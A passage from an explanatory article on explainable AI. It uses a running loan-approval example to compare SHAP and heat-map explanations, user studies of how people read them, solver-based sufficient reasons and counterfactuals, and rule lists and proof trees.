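A's chart can change a great deal even when A and the loan model stay the same. One reason is that it depends on the baseline, the case or group with which the software compares A. The scores above compare A with all eight kinds of applicant. Other procedures use a single reference applicant, as the Wells Fargo researchers did for refusal notices. Then v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take A's values and the rest take the reference applicant's values.

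| Compared with | Record | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, equally likely | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 |
| Someone with a clean record, sufficient income and low debt | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone with a clean record, insufficient income and low debt | −0.833 | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| Applicant B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model approves the applicants in the second and third rows, but A's debt accounts for none of the difference from one and a third of the difference from the other. The model refuses both A and B, so that comparison has no difference to divide among the inputs. Each row is a correct answer to a different "why me and not them?" question, so a chart is hard to interpret if it doesn't show its baseline.

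When inputs are correlated, their values also depend on how the software fills in missing facts. Suppose half the bank's customers have both a clean record and low debt, the other half have neither, and income is unrelated to both. High debt then always means a bad record. If the software uses this link when filling in missing facts, A's debt alone is enough to predict refusal, and record and debt get −0.25 each. If it ignores the link, record gets −0.458 and debt −0.083. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way but allow the second as a simplification.

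Taking correlations into account can give a long bar to an input that the formula never uses, but ignoring them means running the model on customers who do not exist, such as people with clean records and high debt. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Shapley methods have split into competing versions that define an absent input differently.

Even correct attributions can suggest a false cause. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a measurement, G, depends both on whether someone has diabetes and on another factor, C. High values of C get negative scores because they could also explain a high G, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. A user could wrongly conclude from these scores that C protects against diabetes.

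Describing the same facts differently also changes the bars, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. In the loan model, an engineer could merge income and debt into a single input, "can afford the loan", which is true if income is sufficient or debt is low. Every decision would stay the same, but A's chart would show −0.438 for the record and +0.063 for affordability, and would no longer have a negative bar for debt.

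Designers usually limit the number of bars, which can hide information the user needs. B's income and debt have equal scores, so a chart with room for two bars has to drop one. If it drops debt, B may think only a higher income would help, when paying off debt would do just as well once the record is clean.

Colours have no fixed meaning in heat maps. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks strong support for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others. Software may also scale each heat map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A map of [0.05, 0; 0, 0.1] would then look identical to [0.5, 0; 0, 1.0], and readers could not compare the strength of evidence in two photographs by eye.

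Smoothing makes a heat map look more precise than it is. For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was only 14 cells by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on a photograph 224 pixels wide. Software can enlarge the map by blending neighbouring cells. For example, enlarging a two-by-two map with rows [0.5, 0] and [0, 1.0] to three by three puts 0.375 in the centre, a value that comes entirely from the blending. A smooth edge around a tumour or a face may also come from blending.

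A chart's labels can be hard to read even when its numbers are right. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP charts for languages written from right to left can have misaligned labels and separated letters.

### How people read these charts

Even specialists have misread these charts. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reported on 11 data scientists who examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each used either SHAP or charts of a type of model designed to be readable. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem there. One who saw the spike concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

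The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on charts of single predictions, and more than half did not understand it at all. Those who used SHAP read their charts less accurately than those who used the readable model. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few said they were suspicious, and they rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

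Lay readers do better when the question is simple. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used one of six kinds of display to explain seven loan decisions to each of 438 people, most with little or no machine learning experience. They asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. LIME's display had the highest average score (41.2), just ahead of the SHAP waterfall (39.7) and force plots (38.7). If-then rules (23.0) and curves for each input (23.9) scored much lower. All the displays used the same underlying attributions, so LIME's small lead over SHAP came from the drawing, not the method.

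These questions suited the bar charts because bars show direction and size. But participants found SHAP's use of red for positive and blue for negative counterintuitive. When asked which features had helped them understand the model, 16 named the base value as most useful and 52 as least useful, although readers need it to interpret a SHAP bar properly. How well participants thought they had understood was only weakly related to their scores.

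Xuan and colleagues suggest that people mostly read correctly what a chart shows, but fill any gaps with their own assumptions about how it works, which would explain both sets of results. They call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details that people need to read them correctly. Testing only whether people can find the longest bar will not reveal these assumptions.

In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people felt that a system was more predictable when they saw heat maps than when they saw bar charts of the same information. The experiment could not establish whether that feeling was justified. The researchers suspect that bars make people underestimate the scores, and suggest filling the rest of each bar's track with a second colour.

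*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested 455 people on heat maps from several methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They averaged 73% confidence but 51.4% accuracy, about what guessing would give. The study also compared three colour scales, one of them designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but felt less confident. The accessible scale did not close this gap in confidence and sometimes widened it.

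Results look much better when the task is to recognise an object. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people guessed what was in photographs that were masked to show only the highlighted parts. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, a SHAP-based method that scores whole regions. However, they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. Neither accuracy nor preference measures whether people understood the network. For example, a mask that reveals a whole dog will help people to say "dog" even if the network relied on the grass.

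### Where these methods are in use

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for attributions and discusses their role in fraud detection, credit assessment and healthcare, where people usually make the final decision. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP ubiquitous, though they want to replace its scores. LIME is still a standard baseline in new studies. Grad-CAM and its successors, first used to explain photograph classification, are now also used for object detection, image captioning and medical scans. This evidence does not show how many patients or loan applicants see these pictures.

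The charts often go first to engineers, who pass them on. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. An engineer hands over a ranked list of inputs, believing it explains the model. The doctor or energy trader who receives it wants to know why one input outranks another and what would happen if they changed something, but the list doesn't contain that information.

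*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations the GDPR requires and showed them SHAP plots. Some found the plots confusing, and one wrote "too difficult for me". But the experts considered the plots partly suitable for contesting a decision, because even customers who did not understand the chart would know what to ask about. For both A and B, that would mean asking about the payment record first.

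## Proving which facts settled the decision and what would change it

The payment record has the longest bar in both applicants' SHAP charts, yet with a clean record, A would get the loan and B would still be refused. To tell the two cases apart, a lender needs statements about the model that are either true or false, and a way to check them for every possible applicant. Researchers began computing such statements for learned models around 2018, according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024). They use solvers, programs that either find values meeting all of a set of conditions or prove that no such values exist.

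### Sufficient reasons and minimal change sets

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that contains no unnecessary facts. A has only one, {record}, because the model refuses everyone with a bad record. It does not include income, although income had a bar in A's chart. Létoffé and colleagues criticise SHAP scores for this kind of conflict. B has two sufficient reasons, {record} and {income, debt}. The second is sufficient because the model refuses anyone with insufficient income and high debt, even if their record is clean.

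Minimal change sets are the smallest sets of facts that could flip the decision if changed. A has one, {record}, and B has two, {record, income} and {record, debt}.

In symbols, let x be the applicant's facts, f the model, F the set of all facts and S some of them. S guarantees the decision if

for every possible case z: z_S = x_S implies f(z) = f(x)

and S can flip the decision if

for some possible case z: z_{F∖S} = x_{F∖S} and f(z) ≠ f(x)

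Here z_S = x_S means that the two cases agree on every fact in S, and F∖S is the set of facts outside S. A set is a sufficient reason if it meets the first condition but would stop meeting it if any fact were removed. A minimal change set is defined in the same way for the second condition. "Smallest" therefore means that the set contains no unnecessary facts, so {income, debt} counts as a sufficient reason for B even though {record} has fewer facts. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes this from the stricter requirement of using the fewest possible facts, which can be much harder to meet.

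Each family of sets determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one fact with every set in a family. To hit both of B's sufficient reasons, {record} and {income, debt}, a set must contain the record and at least one of the other two facts. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {record, income} and {record, debt}, which are B's minimal change sets. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both of these are {record} and {income, debt}, B's sufficient reasons.

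In every model, changing a set of facts can flip the decision exactly when the set includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason. If the set misses a sufficient reason, every fact in that reason keeps its value and the decision stands. If it includes a fact from every sufficient reason, the facts outside it contain no complete reason, so they do not guarantee the decision and some change within the set will flip it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, note that this duality has made it possible to efficiently list both the sufficient reasons and the sets that can flip the decision, because each set a program finds narrows the search for the rest.

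### Dropping one fact at a time

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the facts and remove those that are not needed:

1. Fix every fact at the applicant's value.
2. Release one fact, and ask the solver for a case that matches the facts still fixed but gets a different decision.
3. If the solver proves that no such case exists, leave the fact out for good. If it finds one, put the fact back.
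4. Do the same for each remaining fact, once.

For B, starting with the record, the steps are as follows.

| Fact released | Facts still fixed | Case the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| record | insufficient income, high debt | none | leave record out |
| income | high debt | clean record, sufficient income, high debt: approved | put income back |
| debt | insufficient income | clean record, insufficient income, low debt: approved | put debt back |

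The answer is {income, debt}. If the program starts with debt instead, it can leave out debt and then income, because the bad record alone still guarantees refusal. The answer is then {record}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with the record give {income, debt} and the other four give {record}.

One pass is enough because releasing more facts only adds possible cases. If the solver finds an approved applicant after releasing income, that applicant remains possible when other facts are released too. A similar pass finds a minimal change set. It starts with every fact free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if an approved case remains. If B's income is fixed first, the result is {record, debt}.

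The order in which a lender tests the facts can affect what an applicant checks. A lender that always released the record first would tell B only about income and debt. That answer would be true, but it would not prompt B to check the record for mistakes.

### Putting a model into a form the solver can use

The solver needs the model written as a set of conditions. For a single decision tree, the conditions are the paths from the top question to each outcome, and a simple program can check them without a solver. Suppose the loan model's tree asks about the record, then income, then debt. Two paths end in approval, and both require a clean record. The first also requires sufficient income, and the second applies when income is insufficient but debt is low. B's insufficient income rules out the first path and high debt rules out the second, so {income, debt} guarantees refusal.

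An applicant's path through a decision tree can include facts that the decision didn't depend on. If the tree tested income first, A's path would be "sufficient income, bad record, refuse", though only the record matters. Marques-Silva reports that these paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant facts. This qualifies Rudin's case for readable models, because a person may be able to read every line of a tree and still not see which facts were enough to settle the decision.

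The loan model is monotone, meaning that a better record, more income or less debt never turns an approval into a refusal. A program can therefore test whether some facts guarantee refusal by setting the others to their most favourable values and running the model once. With B's income and debt fixed and the record clean, the model still refuses, so B's income and debt guarantee refusal whatever the record.

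Boosted trees, a common choice for data in tables, add up the outputs of many small trees and choose a class by the sign of the total. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give this example of one tree:

| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
| age 30 or over, income 50,000 or more | −1 |
| age 30 or over, income below 50,000 | +1 |
| age 25 to 29 | +3 |
| age under 25 | −2 |

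Each row becomes an if-then formula, and another formula adds up the trees' outputs. If this tree were the whole model, a 22-year-old earning 60,000 would fall in the negative class, and the sufficient reason would be {age}. For a 40-year-old with the same income, the sufficient reason would be {age, income}, because a different income could raise the output to +1 and a different age could raise it to +3.

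In a neural network, the common ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, s). If L and U are the lowest and highest values that s can take, with L below zero and U above it, these conditions describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz, z ∈ {0, 1}

The first and third conditions force y to equal s when z is 1, and the second and fourth force y to be 0 when z is 0. Each neuron has its own z, so twenty neurons have more than a million on/off patterns. The solver can rule out many of these patterns at once, but in the worst case the work grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

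Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, avoid some of this work by first calculating a rough range for each neuron and calling the solver only if the ranges leave the answer open. For example, a network has inputs u = 0.7 and v = 0.2, two hidden neurons p = max(0, u + v) and q = max(0, u − v), and outputs p + q and p − q. The first output wins, 1.4 to 0.4. If v may vary between 0.2 and 0.5, the first output stays between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so the explanation does not need v and the solver does not have to run. The calculation still helps when the output ranges overlap, because a neuron whose range lies entirely above or below zero needs no switch.

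### Which models are within reach

A program can quickly find one sufficient reason for decision trees, monotone models and naive Bayes classifiers (which multiply a separate probability for each input). The problem is hard for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a single decision tree, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports, but finding the shortest change set for a tree is easy. Marques-Silva argues that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to practice because solvers have improved greatly and routinely handle problems that are hard in theory.

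Recent running times support him for small models.

| Model | Number of inputs | Average time for one sufficient reason | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 50 per class, up to 4 questions deep | 7 to 60 | 1.5 seconds | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Neural network, hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | 7 to 60 | 0.24 seconds | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Neural network, 6 layers of 12 neurons | 64 | 2.1 seconds | Gomes and colleagues |
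| Neural network, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 784 | 126 seconds | Gomes and colleagues |

For the network in the third row, Gomes and colleagues cut the time of about 19 seconds by 89%. On the smallest networks their method was often slower, because calculating the ranges took longer than the solver would have. Proofs of this kind could well be feasible for a bank's credit model built from boosted trees, but they are not feasible for a language model with billions of weights.

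*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) saves time on image classifiers by working on a smaller copy of the network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the copy outputs a range of scores wide enough to include any score the original could give. If the lowest score for the chosen class is above the highest score for every other class, the proof also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for an altered image that seems to change the class and runs it through the original network. If the class does change, the pixel being tested has to stay in the reason. If it doesn't, the merging caused the overlap, so the program splits some neurons again and retries.

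In the paper's small example, the original network scores one class 15 and the other 46. With two of the three inputs fixed, the merged copy gives ranges of 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, which don't overlap, so the two inputs are proven sufficient for the decision. With only one input fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the test fails. Separating one of the three merged neurons from the other two narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the single input is sufficient.

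This refinement took 41% less time than the standard method on handwritten digits, 36% less on small colour photographs and 56% less on traffic signs. It was still slow, averaging about 2.8 hours per traffic sign instead of 6.5. The guarantee is also narrower than the loan model's, because it lets the other pixels vary only within a set distance of their original values. Marques-Silva sees this restriction as the main route to larger networks, since it lets researchers reuse tools built to test whether small changes to an image can fool a classifier. A user would need to know the distance, because a reason that holds under slight changes in brightness may not hold if someone covers part of the sign.

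### Reasons that are too long

Miller found that people expect one or two causes, but sufficient reasons often contain many more. In the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, sufficient reasons averaged 9 facts for boosted trees and almost 20 for neural networks, from data with about 27 facts per case. For the digit images, the reasons that Bassan and colleagues obtained within a 100-second time limit averaged 204 pixels. A list of 204 pixels is no easier to take in than a heat map, though the pixels can be drawn on the image.

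Minimal change sets are much shorter. In the same tests, they averaged about two facts for both kinds of model, and at least half contained just one. So the objection matters more to an auditor who wants a guarantee than to an applicant who wants to know what prevented approval.

A reason can also be more useful if it covers more values. "Income is 21,450" is a poor explanation if any income below 30,000 would have led to the same refusal. Inflated explanations replace the exact value with the whole set of values for which the decision is still guaranteed. Marques-Silva notes that this does not increase the computational complexity of finding one explanation.

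Every case that a reason covers gets the same decision, but the model may be far less sure about some of them. Chagas and colleagues found that shorter reasons can guarantee less confidence. On census data with 14 facts per person, the model's average confidence for one of the two classes was 87%. The usual sufficient reasons had 4.9 facts and guaranteed a confidence of only 58% on average, while reasons with 6.7 facts guaranteed 84%. A loan officer who reads the shorter reason would therefore be wrong to assume that the model is equally sure about everyone it covers.

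### Impossible applicants

The guarantee covers every combination of facts, including ones that never occur. Suppose nobody with high debt has a clean record, perhaps because the credit bureau marks down anyone who owes too much. B's reason {income, debt} is then longer than necessary, since high debt alone ensures a bad record and therefore a refusal. The solver keeps income in the reason only because of an imaginary applicant with a clean record, sufficient income and high debt.

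*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) shows that adding the known constraints to the solver's conditions is not enough, because superfluous reasons then also count as sufficient. For applicant A, {debt} would count alongside {record}. This is logically correct, but only because high debt implies a bad record, and A might waste money paying off the debt. In one of the paper's constructed examples, with 21 yes/no facts, a single decision has 184,756 superfluous reasons in addition to the one that reflects how the model works.

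Their remedy is to compare which possible applicants each reason covers. {record} covers everyone with a bad record, including those with low debt, whereas {debt} covers only some of these people, so the program discards {debt}. If the two facts always occurred together, both reasons would cover the same people and the program could not use this test to choose between them. The method also makes the search for reasons considerably harder. Working from a sample of cases makes the search faster, but Cooper and Amgoud show that the reasons for different decisions may then conflict.

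Someone also has to know the constraints. Marques-Silva describes work that infers them from data, but a combination missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. A program that treats it as impossible could give an unusual applicant a false guarantee.

### Many valid reasons

B has two sufficient reasons, and a model with forty inputs may have thousands for one decision. Showing only one lets whoever chooses the order influence what the applicant sees, and showing all of them may be useless. One compromise is to report which facts appear in every reason and which appear in at least one. For A, the record appears in every reason. For B, each of the three facts appears in at least one reason but none appears in both, so B can see that no single fact is to blame.

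The two minimal change sets give B a better answer, which is "You need a clean record, and also either sufficient income or low debt." This answer is short and complete, and does not depend on the order of testing. With larger models, a designer may have to choose a few change sets, but the applicant can at least judge them by which changes are possible.

### Probabilistic reasons and Anchors

A guarantee with no exceptions may force many facts into a reason just to exclude a handful of odd cases. A probabilistic sufficient reason needs to hold only with probability δ, for example 95%:

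Pr( f(z) = f(x) given z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

The probability depends on how common each kind of loan applicant is. If all eight kinds are equally common, the model refuses 75% of applicants with high debt. At a threshold of 75%, {debt} would count as a reason for A's refusal, even though A would still be refused after paying off the debt. A higher threshold would exclude {debt} in this example, but the same problem could occur at 95% in a model with rarer exceptions.

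Looser reasons can also be harder to compute, because adding a true fact about A can lower the probability of refusal. The model refuses 75% of applicants who match A on debt, but only 50% of those who also match A on income, because their income is sufficient and a clean record is then enough for approval. A program that released the record first would put it back because the probability would be only 50%, although releasing the record and income together would have left {debt}, at 75%. Facts that can't be released one at a time may still be releasable together, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm may stop too early. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding a probabilistic reason with no superfluous facts is hard even for a single decision tree, for which finding a strict one is easy.

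Anchors, a widely used method, relies on sampling instead of a solver. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, introduced it in 2018. It takes conditions from the case, such as "the payment record is bad", generates altered copies of the case that meet them, and runs the model on the copies. It then searches for a rule under which the model nearly always gives the original output. The rule's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all cases that match it.

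Since Anchors needs only the model's outputs, it works on systems far too large for a proof. It is also fast, taking about a second or less per image on the image sets that Bassan and colleagues used. But its rules were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the colour photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. Anchors aims for high precision, not certainty, so this is a stricter test than its designers set. The results still matter to end users, because someone who reads "if these parts are present, the system answers 'stop sign'" will probably assume the rule always holds.

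Another weakness is that rules about images often refer to arbitrary patches. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) replaces patches with objects, and words with topics. Its framework, UnCLE, tests whether a child in a photograph matters by having an image generator produce a version without the child, instead of greying out squares. UnCLE works with Anchors, LIME, SHAP and LORE, which fits a small decision tree to the altered cases and reads rules and counterfactuals from it. It raised the explanations' measured fidelity to the model by 56.8% on average. The generators made the requested change in 96.8% of test samples, so a few explanations will rest on faulty edits. An applicant or a doctor would probably find a rule about objects easier to use than one about patches, but it is even further from a proof.

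### How to get a different decision

A minimal change set lists facts but not the values they need. B may learn that income and the record would have to change without learning how much income would be enough. A counterfactual gives the values: "With a clean record and an income of 30,000, you would have got the loan."

The most common way to find one is to search for the closest case with a different decision. An influential method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

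λ × (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where t is the output the applicant wants, d is the distance from the real case, and a larger λ puts more weight on reaching the target. Growing Spheres, another method, tries random cases in widening rings around the applicant until one gets a different decision. DiCE searches for a varied set of counterfactuals, so that the applicant has a choice.

All of these depend on what counts as close. Suppose the bank regards an income of 30,000 as sufficient and a debt of 5,000 as low, and B earns 27,000 and owes 9,000. B has to mend the record and either earn 3,000 more or repay 4,000 of the debt. If the program compares these two options by amount of money, it will recommend the raise. If it counts changed facts, they tie. If B can save 500 a month but has no prospect of a raise, repayment is much closer in practice, since it takes eight months.

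Ignatiev and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which starts from a minimal change set. They used 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets. The table gives the average number of facts to change according to each method.

| Method | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change set | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 20.1 |

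The last row looks worse than it is, because that method is designed to keep the total size of the changes small, not their number. Many tiny adjustments may help an engineer locate the model's decision boundary, but they are useless as advice to an applicant. The method also failed to return a valid case for 8% of the decisions by boosted trees and 11% of those by neural networks. DiCE almost never failed, and on boosted trees it was faster than the solver.

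#### Changes a person can make

The closest case may be one that the applicant cannot reach. Nobody can become younger, and a pensioner may have no way to raise their income. The simplest solution is to decide before the search begins which facts the applicant can change, and hold the others constant. If B's income cannot rise, the solver returns {record, debt}. If the record cannot change either, the solver proves that no combination of the remaining changes will get B the loan, which would save B from paying off a debt in the hope of getting it.

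Facts also affect each other outside the model. B might take out a second loan to clear the missed payments, which would repair the record but increase the debt. A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but repairing a payment record may take two years. If A loses income during that time, a clean record will no longer be enough, and the explanation "a clean record would have got you this loan" leaves out this risk.

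#### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Ignatiev and colleagues deal with this problem by adding the facts that must stay as they are. Their explanation states which facts to change, what to change them to, and which facts to keep. The new decision then holds even if everything else varies. The program first finds a minimal set of facts to change and a case that gets the other decision. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new decision that includes all the changed facts, and they prove that such a reason always exists. The other facts in that reason are the ones the person has to keep.

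For A, the change is to a clean record. The new case still has sufficient income and high debt, and its sufficient reason is {record, income}. The advice becomes, "If you get a clean record and keep your income sufficient, the model will approve you whatever happens to your debt." For B, changing the record and income already guarantees approval, so B doesn't need to keep anything else the same.

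Adding this guarantee does not increase the number of facts to change. The program took an average of about two seconds for boosted trees and a third of a second for neural networks. But the list of facts to keep can be long, averaging 8 for boosted trees and about 20 for neural networks. An applicant may not be able to keep 20 facts unchanged for two years. On average, 58% of the facts were free to vary for boosted trees, but only 17% for neural networks, or 22% when the program moved the new case further from the model's boundary.

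Ignatiev and colleagues ran an ordinary search, DiCE, on boosted trees and then found a sufficient reason for its output. In 23% of cases the reason left out at least one of the recommended changes, so the applicant would have been told to change something that the guarantee did not require. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, this happened in 99% of cases.

A more complete answer would list every closest case that gets a different decision. B has two, which together show that B could change the decision by mending the record and fixing either income or debt. For boosted trees, one decision had 17,697 closest cases, and for 428 of the 3,755 decisions the program had not finished after five minutes.

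#### When the bank changes the model

Even a proof holds only for the model that the solver examined. Suppose B mends the record and pays off the debt over two years, while the bank retrains the model to approve only applicants with a clean record and sufficient income. The bank then refuses B again, although B followed advice that was correct for the old model. If B had mended the record and raised their income instead of paying off the debt, the new model would have approved the loan.

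Some methods test suggested changes on altered versions of the model to find ones that should still work if the model shifts slightly. Ignatiev and colleagues note that methods based on such perturbations offer no guarantee for the model itself. Their own option of choosing a case well clear of the boundary might help, since a slight shift would be less likely to overturn the decision. However, they introduced it to shorten the list of facts to keep and did not test it on updated models. No search can anticipate a deliberate change of policy. A bank could solve the problem more directly by dating its advice and promising to honour it for a fixed period.

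#### Whether people understand the advice

Studies with users have had mixed results. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites several in which condition-like explanations helped people predict a model's output better than attributions did. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, if-then rules did much worse than bar charts, but the study's questions suited bar charts, and a rule does not rank its conditions.

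Counterfactuals can also mislead, since most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that the inputs mentioned were the most important ones. B might conclude from a counterfactual about the record and income that debt hardly matters. Showing both routes, or stating them in a sentence joined by "or", would prevent that misunderstanding.

People may also take a counterfactual as a promise about what will happen in their lives, when it only describes what would change the model's decision. The difference is smaller in the loan example, because the applicant wants the model's approval. Even then, following advice to raise one's income on paper or move a debt to a relative could win the loan without making it any easier to repay.

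## Showing the rules, arguments or proof behind a conclusion

A solver can prove that B's income and debt guarantee a refusal without showing B a single step. Some systems reach their conclusions by steps that a person could follow, and for these the reasoning itself can serve as the explanation. A bank could print the loan model as a rule list, which readers follow from the top until a condition fits:

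1. If the record is bad, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is sufficient, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Line 3 applies only to people who get past lines 1 and 2. If A read only that line, A might pay off the debt and still fail at line 1. A rule set avoids this because each rule can be read on its own: approve if the record is clean and income is sufficient, approve if the record is clean and debt is low, and refuse everyone else.

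Readers seem to find rule sets easier than rule lists. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment in which people interpreted rule sets faster and more accurately. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates that asked them to make predictions using five kinds of rule model. The students were least accurate with the only model that joined its rules with "else if", though the models also differed in other ways.

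*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that lengthening an explanation with extra lines or newly defined concepts slowed readers much more than repeating variables did. A bank can shorten its rules by defining "can afford the loan" as "income is sufficient or debt is low", but readers may need longer to use them.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. People found the longer rules more plausible on two of the four datasets and showed no general preference for shorter ones. A user may therefore find "refused because of a bad record and high debt" more convincing than "refused because of a bad record", even if the debt made no difference to the decision.

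### The debate over readable models

Rudin argues for readable models partly because she fears that explaining black boxes will perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote, adds that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error matters little. In a high-stakes decision, even one error could be unacceptable. The tutorial also criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy they would lose.

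One reply is that people may be able to read a model without understanding it. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable just because they use symbols. Marques-Silva's decision trees with redundant facts and MYCIN's unexplained tetracycline rule support this view. And for some tasks, such as answering questions in free text, nobody has a rule list that could replace a language model.

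None of this weakens Rudin's argument about loans much. A bank can fit a rule list and a black-box model to the same repayment records and compare their errors before choosing one. If the rule list is as accurate, the bank has little reason to prefer a model that needs a separate explanation.

### From a rule trace to a proof tree

Suppose that applicant C has a clean record, insufficient income and low debt, and that the bank's program uses three rules for approval:

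1. If the record is clean and the applicant can afford the loan, approve.
2. If income is sufficient, the applicant can afford the loan.
3. If debt is low, the applicant can afford the loan.

The program starts from the goal, "approve", and works backwards. It tries rule 1 and finds that the record is clean. It then needs to establish that C can afford the loan, so it tries rule 2, which fails, and rule 3, which succeeds. A trace lists all of these events in order. A proof tree leaves out the failed attempt and shows what supports what:

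```
approve                                  (rule 1)
├── the record is clean                  (fact)
└── the applicant can afford the loan    (rule 3)
    └── debt is low                      (fact)
```

Each statement follows from the ones directly beneath it, so C can check one step without reading the rest. The facts at the ends of the branches, a clean record and low debt, are C's sufficient reason. The tree also shows how those facts lead to the decision.

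B's refusal is harder to draw because these rules only lead to approval. If the bank added rules for refusing, B would have two trees, one starting from the bad record and the other from income and debt. Whoever picks the tree influences what B checks, just as the order of testing did with sufficient reasons.

Neither a trace nor a tree shows why the program followed a particular strategy, such as trying income before debt. Čyras and colleagues write that a second generation of expert systems therefore added explanations of strategy. A medical student might want such an explanation, but C probably would not.

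### Shortening and drawing larger proofs

Much of the work on displaying proofs concerns ontologies, formal vocabularies that define how terms relate. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the definitions. The results can be absurd, and someone then has to find the definitions responsible. One example from the research literature is the conclusion that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand.

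Since 2008 the ontology editor Protégé has been able to show a justification for a conclusion, which is a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022), in *Evonne*, note that even with a justification, it is often not obvious why the conclusion follows. Their tool, Evonne, draws the steps from the justification to the conclusion and has several ways to keep the drawing small.

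When the reasoner produces several proofs, Evonne searches for the smallest or shallowest. For more complex logics, it builds proofs by "forgetting", which removes a term but keeps every conclusion that can be stated without it. Forgetting "can afford the loan" merges rules 1 and 3 into "if the record is clean and debt is low, approve", and C's proof shrinks to a single step. These steps are coarser, so the reader has to take in more at once. The search for small proofs can also be slow. In one test, the most thorough method made proofs 5% smaller on average than the quick one, but it finished 279 of 327 proofs within five minutes, while the quick one finished 325.

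Evonne can also hide what the user already knows. A doctor who lists "gland" and "sebaceous gland" as familiar terms will not see a proof that a sebaceous gland is a gland. One test used 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, with existing specialist vocabularies as the lists of familiar terms. The proof became smaller in 770 cases, and in 91 of those nothing remained to explain. In the others, the average size was between 68% and 93% of the original, depending on the vocabulary. Every conclusion tested involved at least five familiar terms, so proofs for a random selection would probably have shrunk less.

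Users can view a proof as a tree or as a vertical list with links at the side, which leaves room for long statements. A third layout folds the whole proof into one node between the premises and the conclusion, and the user pulls out steps from either end. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) reports that the reasoner's rules affect which layout works best. Proofs from the Elk reasoner use each statement soon after it appears, which suits reading from top to bottom. Textbook rules more often give shallow trees, which need less scrolling.

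### Trees against text

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four experiments for *In the Head of the Beholder* to find out which displays different people understand best. They expected people with more experience or ability in logic to do better with trees, and others to do better with text.

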